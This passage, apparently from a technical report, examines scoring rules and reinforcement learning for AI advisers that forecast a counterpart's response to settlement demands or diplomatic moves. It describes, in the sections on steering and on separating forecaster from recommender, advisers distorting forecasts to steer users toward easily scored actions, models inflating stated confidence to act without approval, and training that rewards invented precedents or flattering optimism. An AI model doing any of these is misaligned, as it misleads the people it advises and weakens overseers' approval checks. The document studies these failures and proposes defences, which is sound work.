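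The loss can be larger. Suppose the user would also consider demanding $350,000, which the defendant has a 2% chance of accepting. If the adviser reports a 3% chance of acceptance for each of the smaller demands, $350,000 looks best. The adviser's expected score is then about 0.02, which would look excellent in the firm's records, but the user gives up $27,400 on average.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, as Boeken and colleagues adapt it, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the user takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest expert expects a Brier score of 0.25. An expert who reports 20% for the better action gets the user to take the worse one and expects a better score, 0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the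 possible outcomes alike can reliably lead the user to the right action. Boeken and colleagues add that if forecasts can influence the user's choice in any way, ordinary scoring rules can even reward lying about the action the user takes.

Voiding the forecasts for demands that the user didn't make does not help. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that rule in 1999 for markets in which people bet on the results of possible decisions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. An expert believes that wind is the better investment, but the market's forecast for wind is already right, so the expert can't earn anything by improving it. The market is too optimistic about solar, and the expert can profit from correcting that only if the company invests in solar. The expert can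 therefore profit by claiming that wind has no chance, so that the company chooses solar.

Hudson produced this behavior in small models with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. When training rewarded the models for their effect on the user's choice as well as for accuracy, their forecasts became more accurate for the action the user chose but less accurate across the full set of actions, and the user's results stopped improving. Hudson built the incentive in, so the experiment doesn't show that commercial assistants steer their users. An assistant that learns only from old disputes gets no reward for steering, because it can't affect how they ended. But a firm could accidentally create the incentive if it tried five assistants on live disputes and kept the one with the best average score.

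### Paying the adviser by results

The firm could instead tie the adviser's score to the user's gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that such schemes amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. An adviser with a 1% share of what the user recovers loses 60 dollars on average by steering them to 250,000. (For a language model, these would be points of reward in training.)

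The drawback is that the firm learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the adviser is to recommend the best action, the firm can give it a strict incentive to reveal that action's expected value, but not to reveal the probabilities behind it. For example, a demand for 200,000 dollars is worth 152,000 dollars if the defendant has a 40% chance of accepting and the user has a 45% chance of winning at trial, but also if those chances are 60% and 35%. A user who is afraid of losing at trial needs to know which pair of probabilities is correct.

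Boeken and colleagues show that the firm can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. In the example, the smallest difference is 6,000 dollars, or 60 dollars to an adviser with a 1% share. Suppose the bonus is 60 dollars times one minus the Brier score. Steering the user to 250,000 then raises the expected bonus by 4.80 dollars and costs the adviser 60. If the firm used more than 750 dollars instead of 60 in the bonus, the adviser would again profit from steering. But the firm has to know roughly how far apart the options are in value before it asks.

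Giving the assistant a share in the proceeds also assumes that money is all the user wants. As Hudson notes, the method requires someone to specify the user's goals, and it can fail if the outcome changes those goals or the user's ability to report honestly. An assistant whose reward depends on how satisfied users say they are might learn to talk them into being satisfied.

### Choosing at random

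Chen and colleagues prove that the firm can restore the adviser's incentive to be honest about every demand if there is some chance of the user making each one, and if the firm divides the adviser's score by the chance of the demand the user actually made. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant will never grade, so every question needs some chance of being graded, and the less likely ones have to count for more.

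Suppose the user makes the demand that looks best 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. When the user makes a demand that had a 5% chance, the firm multiplies the adviser's score by 20. Averaged over the random choice, an honest adviser's score is the sum of its scores for all three demands, 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64. Reporting 10% for the 200,000 demand raises the sum to 0.73, so the lie now hurts the adviser.

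This costs the user 1,000 dollars per dispute on average, because the user sometimes deliberately makes a worse demand. The scores are also much noisier. If the draw selects 150,000 and the defendant refuses, that one forecast counts for 7.2, more than eleven times the adviser's usual total. The user also has to make the worse demand whenever the draw selects it. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take an action one knows to be bad is "possibly noncredible", and an adviser who doesn't believe the promise has no reason to be honest.

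### Separating the forecaster from the recommender

An adviser may also care about what its forecast allows it to do. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study AI agents that state how confident they are and may act without approval if the number is high enough. Suppose a firm lets its assistant send a demand without approval whenever it reports at least a 90% chance of acceptance. If the assistant believes the chance is 80%, reporting 90% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01, so any larger reward for acting alone makes the exaggeration worthwhile. Lovén and colleagues found this kind of inflated confidence in experiments with open-weight models from three families.

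One of their solutions is to separate the roles. In a law firm, one system could estimate the chances while a separate program combined them with the user's fallback value and recommended a demand. The forecaster would then gain nothing from having its advice approved. But this doesn't stop the steering in the table above, where simple arithmetic chose the demand and the adviser manipulated the inputs. The firm also has to keep the forecasts it scores from influencing the choice, for example by sealing them in some disputes until the lawyer has sent the demand. The adviser can't steer a lawyer who hasn't read its forecast, so the Brier score works normally again, but the forecast doesn't help the client in those disputes.

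Hudson's alternative is to have two forecasters compete, with each one's score measured against the other's. Neither then gains by steering the user toward an easy question, because the question is equally easy for both. Suppose both give the 200,000-dollar demand a 10% chance, and then one switches to the honest 40%. If the user goes by the more favorable forecast, they will demand 200,000 dollars, and the honest forecaster will beat the other by an average of 0.09. In Hudson's small experiment, training with this competition prevented the steering and could also remove it from models that had already learned it. But the proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. With real forecasters, a user who always believes the more favorable forecast will often believe the less accurate one.

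A firm with many similar disputes can also leave the difficulty of the question out of the score. Boeken and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by the action taken and estimating only the gap between forecast and frequency. For n cases with the same forecast f, in which a share r of the defendants accepted, the estimate is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term subtracts the gap that luck alone would produce. If the adviser said 20% in 20 disputes and six defendants accepted, the result is 0.010 − 0.011 = −0.001, so there is no sign of a real error. An honest adviser expects a score of zero at any demand, so it gains nothing by steering the user to an easier one. But it still has no incentive to be honest about demands that nobody makes.

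### What a law firm or a ministry could use

A plaintiff with one lawsuit can't use any of these scoring methods, but can get a second opinion on the demands that the first adviser advised against. If one adviser gives the defendant a 10% chance of accepting a $200,000 demand and another says 40%, the plaintiff should ask both for their reasons.

Insurers and large law firms have more options. They can seal some forecasts and group similar disputes at little cost. They could also randomize between two demands that look almost equally good. Choosing 250,000 instead of 200,000 one time in twenty would cost an average of 300 dollars per dispute. A law firm would need the client's consent to do this, while an insurer risks only its own money. The adviser would still have no reason to be honest about demands outside the draw. Lawyers who work for a percentage of the award already have a share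 in the outcome, but the Mexico City study suggests this doesn't fully align their interests with their clients'.

In a treaty negotiation, payment by results would require a single measure of success, which governments don't have. Choosing moves at random is worse. A ministry can't decide at random whether to threaten a tariff, and because it will negotiate most treaties only once, it would suffer the harm from a bad move without collecting enough cases to learn from. Separating forecasters from decision-makers is more realistic, since many governments already keep intelligence analysts apart from policy officials. The ministry could have an adviser outside the negotiating team record a forecast for each move under discussion, then read the forecasts after it has acted.

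Comparing forecasts with what the other side did would test only the forecast for the move a ministry made. If an adviser persuades the ministry to drop a planned tariff by warning that the other government would retaliate, no one can tell whether the warning was right, because the tariff was never imposed.

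## Training an adviser on resolved outcomes

An insurer with thousands of closed files can use them to train a model as well as grade one. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The program scores a forecast by comparing it with what the counterpart did, so nobody has to judge whether the forecast sounds sensible.

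### From closed cases to a trained model

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with news. The researchers choose a cutoff date, and a program writes yes-or-no questions about later events using only articles published by that date. A separate language model reads later articles and records what happened, and the researchers discard any question it can't settle with confidence. The model being trained sees only the earlier articles. The events must also be more recent than its earlier training data, or it could remember what happened.

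The model answers each question several times, and its answers differ because it generates text partly at random. Suppose it gives four forecasts of whether a defendant will accept $200,000. Each forecast's reward is its negative Brier score, and the table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the defendant refuses | If the defendant accepts | On average, if the true chance is 40% |
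|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.125 | −0.175 | +0.005 |
| 40% | +0.055 | −0.045 | +0.015 |
| 50% | −0.035 | +0.065 | +0.005 |
| 60% | −0.145 | +0.155 | −0.025 |

Training makes the text that led to above-average forecasts more likely and the text that led to below-average ones less likely. A single refusal pushes the model toward a forecast of 30%, which is too low. Over many such disputes, training reinforces a forecast of 40% the most. The method therefore needs many cases, since any one of them can push the model toward a worse forecast.

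The standard version of this method, called GRPO, also divides each difference by the spread of the rewards in the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this makes forecasts overconfident. If the forecasts cluster around 40%, the rewards are about 1.5 times as spread out after an acceptance as after a refusal, so the division weakens the lesson from acceptances more. By a formula that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derived for large groups, the model then trains as if the true chance were

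(0.4 / 1.5) / (0.4 / 1.5 + 0.6) ≈ 31%.

That is already below the 32.5% threshold for demanding 200,000 dollars. Once the forecasts reach 31%, the same formula moves them toward 23%, and they keep falling. In Bereket and Leskovec's simplest experiment, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every type of event with a true chance below 50%, and 99% for every type above it. It still picked the more likely outcome as often as models trained by other methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Training without the division fixed the problem.

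### Why rewarding correct answers makes a model overconfident

Developers usually train models to reason by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose an adviser must predict a defendant's decision, and the chance of a refusal is 60%. Answering "refuse" scores 0.6 points on average, whether the adviser adds "I'm 60% sure" or "I'm certain". "I can't tell" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing always gives a higher average score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models that were well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

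Their remedy is to have the model state its confidence q and to subtract a Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. "Refuse, 60% sure" now earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while "refuse, certain" earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. "Accept, 40% sure" is just as honest but earns only 0.16. An honest answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average, so the model does best by giving the likeliest answer with the right confidence.

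Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would not work here. The answer "refuse, 60% sure" would earn about −0.07 on average, while an absurd answer such as "the defendant will pay in postage stamps, 0% sure" would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by giving answers that are reliably wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with the ordinary reward, the new one lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%, and reduced calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and how often the answers were right) from 0.37 to 0.03. On other kinds of questions, the calibration error with the new reward was 0.21. That was better than the untrained model's 0.40, but the remaining error suggests that a model calibrated on trivia may be badly calibrated on lawsuits.

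If the model gives only the probability that the defendant will accept, the Brier score is enough. The combined reward is for open questions, such as what the defendant will offer instead. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) uses a similar combination for open questions about the news.

### Five scoring rules compared

Any proper scoring rule gives the best expected reward to an honest forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tested whether the choice of rule still matters by training the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, separately with five rules. It used 7,076 questions for training and held back 965 for testing. The questions covered politics, business, science and sports, and some were about a counterpart's decision, such as whether the Trump administration would suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian goods by a certain date.

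Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of the event. The other two rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family that lets the designer choose where errors count most. Errors count most at low probabilities under Beta(2,8) and near 50% under Beta(8,8). The table's last column shows the chance that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that didn't.

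| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rules improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model's score was about 9% lower than that, and the best of the trained models scored about 19% lower.

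The researchers used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall), more information and less random noise. Reduced bias accounted for more than half of the improvement under both the logarithmic and the Brier rule. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. They seem to have learned, in large part, that most of the events people ask about don't happen. An adviser that applied this lesson to settlement demands, which succeed 40% of the time in the example, would be too pessimistic.

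The rest of the improvement depended on which scoring rule was used in training. The Brier-trained model gained more information, meaning that its forecasts better separated events that happened from those that didn't. The model trained on the logarithmic rule had less noise. A ministry ranking fifty threats by urgency would prefer the extra information, while a plaintiff who asks once and acts on the answer would prefer less noise. The plaintiff could also ask the Brier-trained model five times and use the median forecast. Taking the median of five forecasts improved that model's score from 0.165 to 0.161.

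Over three training runs with each of these two rules, the logarithmic rule had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the difference in information and noise persisted. The study covers one model and one set of questions, and three of its five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions. Still, training improved the score by about 0.02, while choosing between the two most familiar rules changed it by about 0.001. A firm could reasonably train with the Brier score. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), by Mantic, a developer of forecasting systems, reports that using it made training more stable.

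### Training the model to search

In the comparison of scoring rules, the researchers gave the model news articles, but an assistant working on a lawsuit also has to decide what to look up. Good research seems to make the training more effective. Training raised the score of Mantic's model by 7 points when it had research summaries and special forecasting tools, and by 3 points without them, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

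Ye and colleagues trained their model to search as well as forecast. It searched dated news articles and forecast each event at several dates before the event ended, and they scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. Forecasting at several dates gave them 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events. A law firm could similarly collect forecasts on one case at the first demand, after the first reply and a week before trial.

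Training on several dates per event lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 after training on a single date per event. These scores add up errors over all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But three forecasts from one lawsuit share the same defendant and outcome, so the model learns less from them than from forecasts from three lawsuits.

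Training mainly made the model better at judging evidence, and only slightly better at finding it. Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles that it had found before and after training, and the later articles improved those models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06.

Training on resolved outcomes can improve calibration and still leave the forecasts useless. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search and forecast, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They report that it beat four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for the closest (lower is better). But all five did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers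 had excluded those that were nearly settled according to betting-market prices, and a plaintiff's question is often hard for the same reason. Even so, the market prices scored 0.189, so better forecasts were possible.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening their system collected up to 500 questions that should have an answer the next day, saved the models' forecasts, and updated the models once the outcomes were known. Three small models generally improved over eight days. The models can't have seen the outcomes before forecasting them, but on average 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer on time, and the researchers dropped them. If a law firm likewise dropped disputes that lasted more than 60 days, its model would learn mostly about defendants who decide quickly. Training on live client cases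 would also reward the model for steering clients toward predictable outcomes.

### Keeping the outcome out of the file

When training files reveal the outcome, a model learns to look for the giveaway. For example, if half the closed files contain a signed release, the model can learn that a release means the defendant accepted. It will then score well on old files and fail on a live dispute, where no one has signed a release yet.

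Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks in the material the forecaster reads from outcomes the model already learned in its original training. Afifi and colleagues guard against leaks in the material by blocking prediction-market sites, removing text from after the cutoff, and having another language model check every remaining page. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* leaves a wider margin by excluding articles from the last month before a question resolves.

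Some leaks are easy to miss. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, used market prices as the correct answers, but 8 of 1,024 news summaries contained the price or a figure close to it. That is too few to explain the main result, but the author found them only after publishing the first version.

### Records of counterparts' decisions

Many forecasting questions can be drawn from the news, but few of them concern a reply to an offer. The closest published example is Lightning Rod Labs' *Trump-Forecaster*, a model trained to predict what the Trump administration would do. The company generated 2,108 questions from news articles. On 682 test questions, the model scored 0.194 when given relevant news (lower is better), compared with 0.213 before training and 0.200 for GPT-5. The lead over GPT-5 is small enough that it may be luck. Without the news, the model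 scored 0.242, worse than always giving the base rate. The training seems to have taught the model to interpret news about this administration, but it did not make the administration predictable without news.

Several other kinds of record could supply training questions.

| Record | Decision it shows | Typical wait | What is missing | How the outcome could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court dockets | Rulings, verdicts, dismissals and some settlements | Months to years | Offers, replies and most settlement sums | Later filings, or a case summary from after the judgment |
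| Arbitration awards | The arbitrator's decision | Months to over a year | Most commercial awards, which are confidential, and disputes that settled first | A description of the facts taken from the award |
| Strike votes | Whether union members back a strike or accept an offer | Days to weeks | What each side would privately settle for | Articles that mention "the strike" in passing |
| UN votes | Each country's yes, no or abstention | Days to weeks | Bargaining over the text, and resolutions that pass without a vote | The final text, or the model's memory of the vote |
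| Tariff threats | Whether the tariff takes effect by a set date | Weeks to months | Private concessions | Web pages that someone updated later |
| Recorded negotiations, with consent | The reply to each offer | Minutes to months | People who decline to take part | Later messages, or a file name such as "signed" |

Court dockets are the largest source of resolved outcomes, and Lera and colleagues have shown how to remove later documents from them. Dockets could train an adviser to forecast what happens at trial, but not whether a defendant will accept 200,000 dollars, because they rarely record settlement offers. An arbitration award is also a third party's decision, so it helps mainly with estimating the fallback value.

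Union members often authorize a strike to give their negotiators more leverage, so a model could do well by always predicting a yes vote. Whether they will accept a particular pay offer is harder to predict and closer to what an employer wants to know. UN votes cover almost every government, but a vote usually has little effect on the country casting it. Countries also tend to vote as they did on similar resolutions, so a test should compare the model with a forecaster who repeats each country's last vote. Tariff threats matter more to the governments involved, but the 49 that Bloomberg counted are far too few to train on.

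Recorded negotiations fit the settlement question best because they show offers and replies. Insurers' claim files often contain offers and replies too. Both sides should consent to the use of a recording, since it also shows how the counterpart bargains.

Another weakness of ordinary files is that plaintiffs with strong cases tend to demand more and get more. A model trained on these files could learn that raising the demand makes acceptance more likely, and would then advise a plaintiff with a weak case to ask for too much. Researchers who run practice negotiations can avoid this by choosing the opening demand at random. But the participants don't face a $60,000 legal bill, so a developer would still need to test the model on real disputes.

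More data won't help if the questions are poor. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from news made a model worse, while training on a carefully selected set made it better. An insurer should therefore check its outcomes before training on them.

### Training the number but not the explanation

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome. Suppose three answers give a 40% chance of acceptance. One cites the law firm's 80 acceptances in 200 disputes, another cites a precedent that doesn't exist, and the last gives no reason. All three get the same reward. If that reward is above the group's average, training makes the model more likely to produce both the 40% forecast and the invented precedent.

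Afifi and colleagues give an example of poor reasoning that earned a good score. Their trained model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter rejected the pages the model tried to open, and one search returned an article from August 2024. The model then reasoned as if the 2024 election were still to come, listing what Trump might do "if elected" among its uncertainties. It answered 20%, and because no meeting took place, it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04, although a foreign ministry that read the reasoning would have ignored the forecast.

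Over thousands of questions, bad reasoning should make a model somewhat less accurate, so the outcome reward indirectly discourages it. But this effect is weak when a model can score decently by using a base rate alone. The reward also does nothing to make the explanation match what influenced the forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent chain of reasoning may not support the conclusion that follows it, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting, where no one yet knows the outcome.

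### How training on approval can undo it

Developers also train assistants on people's ratings of the answers. A user can rate a forecast months before the defendant decides, and a hopeful plaintiff may prefer a higher number.

Suppose a developer adds the two rewards together, and users' ratings are worth an extra 0.02 for every ten points of optimism. If the true chance is 40% and the model reports q, its expected reward is

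−(q − 0.4)² − 0.24 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 50%. Even a slight preference for good news is therefore enough to cause a ten-point error. If the same thing happened to the user's 45% chance of winning at trial, it would become 55%. The fallback value would then appear to be 160,000 dollars instead of 120,000, and the user would turn down an offer of 150,000 that they should accept.

If the developer trains on outcomes first and on ratings alone afterward, the later training has no outcome score to limit the drift in calibration. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier version, but this only slows the drift. This argument is based on how the rewards work rather than on experiments. Developers therefore have good reason to measure calibration again after every later round of training.

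### A proposal for combining the rewards

The scheme below is a proposal, and its parts have not yet been tested together. It would train the forecast on outcomes, penalize any change in the forecast that depends on who is asking, and check the written answer separately.

For each closed dispute, the developer would prepare the plaintiff's and defendant's versions of the file, as in the side-swap test. The reward for a forecast p would be

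−(p − y)² − w(p − m)²,

where y is the outcome (1 or 0), m is the model's average forecast for the other version, and w sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the true chance is 45%, and the model says 52% to the plaintiff and 38% to the defendant. Each error costs only 0.005 in the expected Brier score, but with w = 1 the gap costs another 0.02. Because the evidence is the same in both versions, the honest forecast is too, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the outcome score. It also needs no outcome, so a developer could apply it to disputes that are still open.

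Outcome training alone may not produce this kind of consistency. *OpenForecaster* reports that the training reduced most kinds of logical contradiction between a model's forecasts but increased those between an event and its opposite by 37% to 46%, depending on the measure. The developer could therefore add a similar penalty whenever the chances of "the defendant will accept" and "the defendant will not accept" don't add up to 100%.

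The model would write its answer to the user only after the system had saved the forecast. A program would check that the probabilities in the answer match the saved forecast and that the arithmetic is right. Another model, which hadn't seen the outcome, would check each stated fact against the file and note whether the answer mentions important missing information, such as who is paying for the defense. These checks would affect only the training of the written answer, so a persuasive explanation couldn't earn a reward for an inaccurate forecast. The model might still learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate, so lawyers should review a sample of the answers.

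User ratings could still improve the tone. If the developer asked users to compare only answers with the same probabilities, users could reward a kinder or clearer explanation but not a more optimistic forecast.

To test the scheme, a developer could train one model on outcomes alone, one with the side-swap penalty added and one with the full scheme. Each training run should be repeated at least three times because results vary between runs, and the test disputes should begin after the last training dispute ended. The developer would compare Brier scores with the base rate and measure the side-swap gap. Lawyers who don't know which model wrote which answer would count false or unsupported reasons. The developer would then train all the models on ordinary user ratings and measure everything again, to see whether this undoes the gains and whether the restricted ratings prevent it.

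The penalty could also make a model ignore what users know. To test for this, the developer should add real evidence, such as the finance director's remark that the board wants to settle, to both versions of some files and check that the forecast still rises. If it rises less than it did before the penalty, w is too high.

The test needs many disputes. In the study that compared scoring rules, 965 questions were enough to measure the Brier-trained model's improvement of 0.021 to within about 0.01 either way. With 200 disputes, the margin would be about 0.02, about as large as the improvement. A single law firm could measure the side-swap gap and check the explanations, but would probably need to pool its files with other firms or an insurer to learn whether the forecasts had become more accurate.
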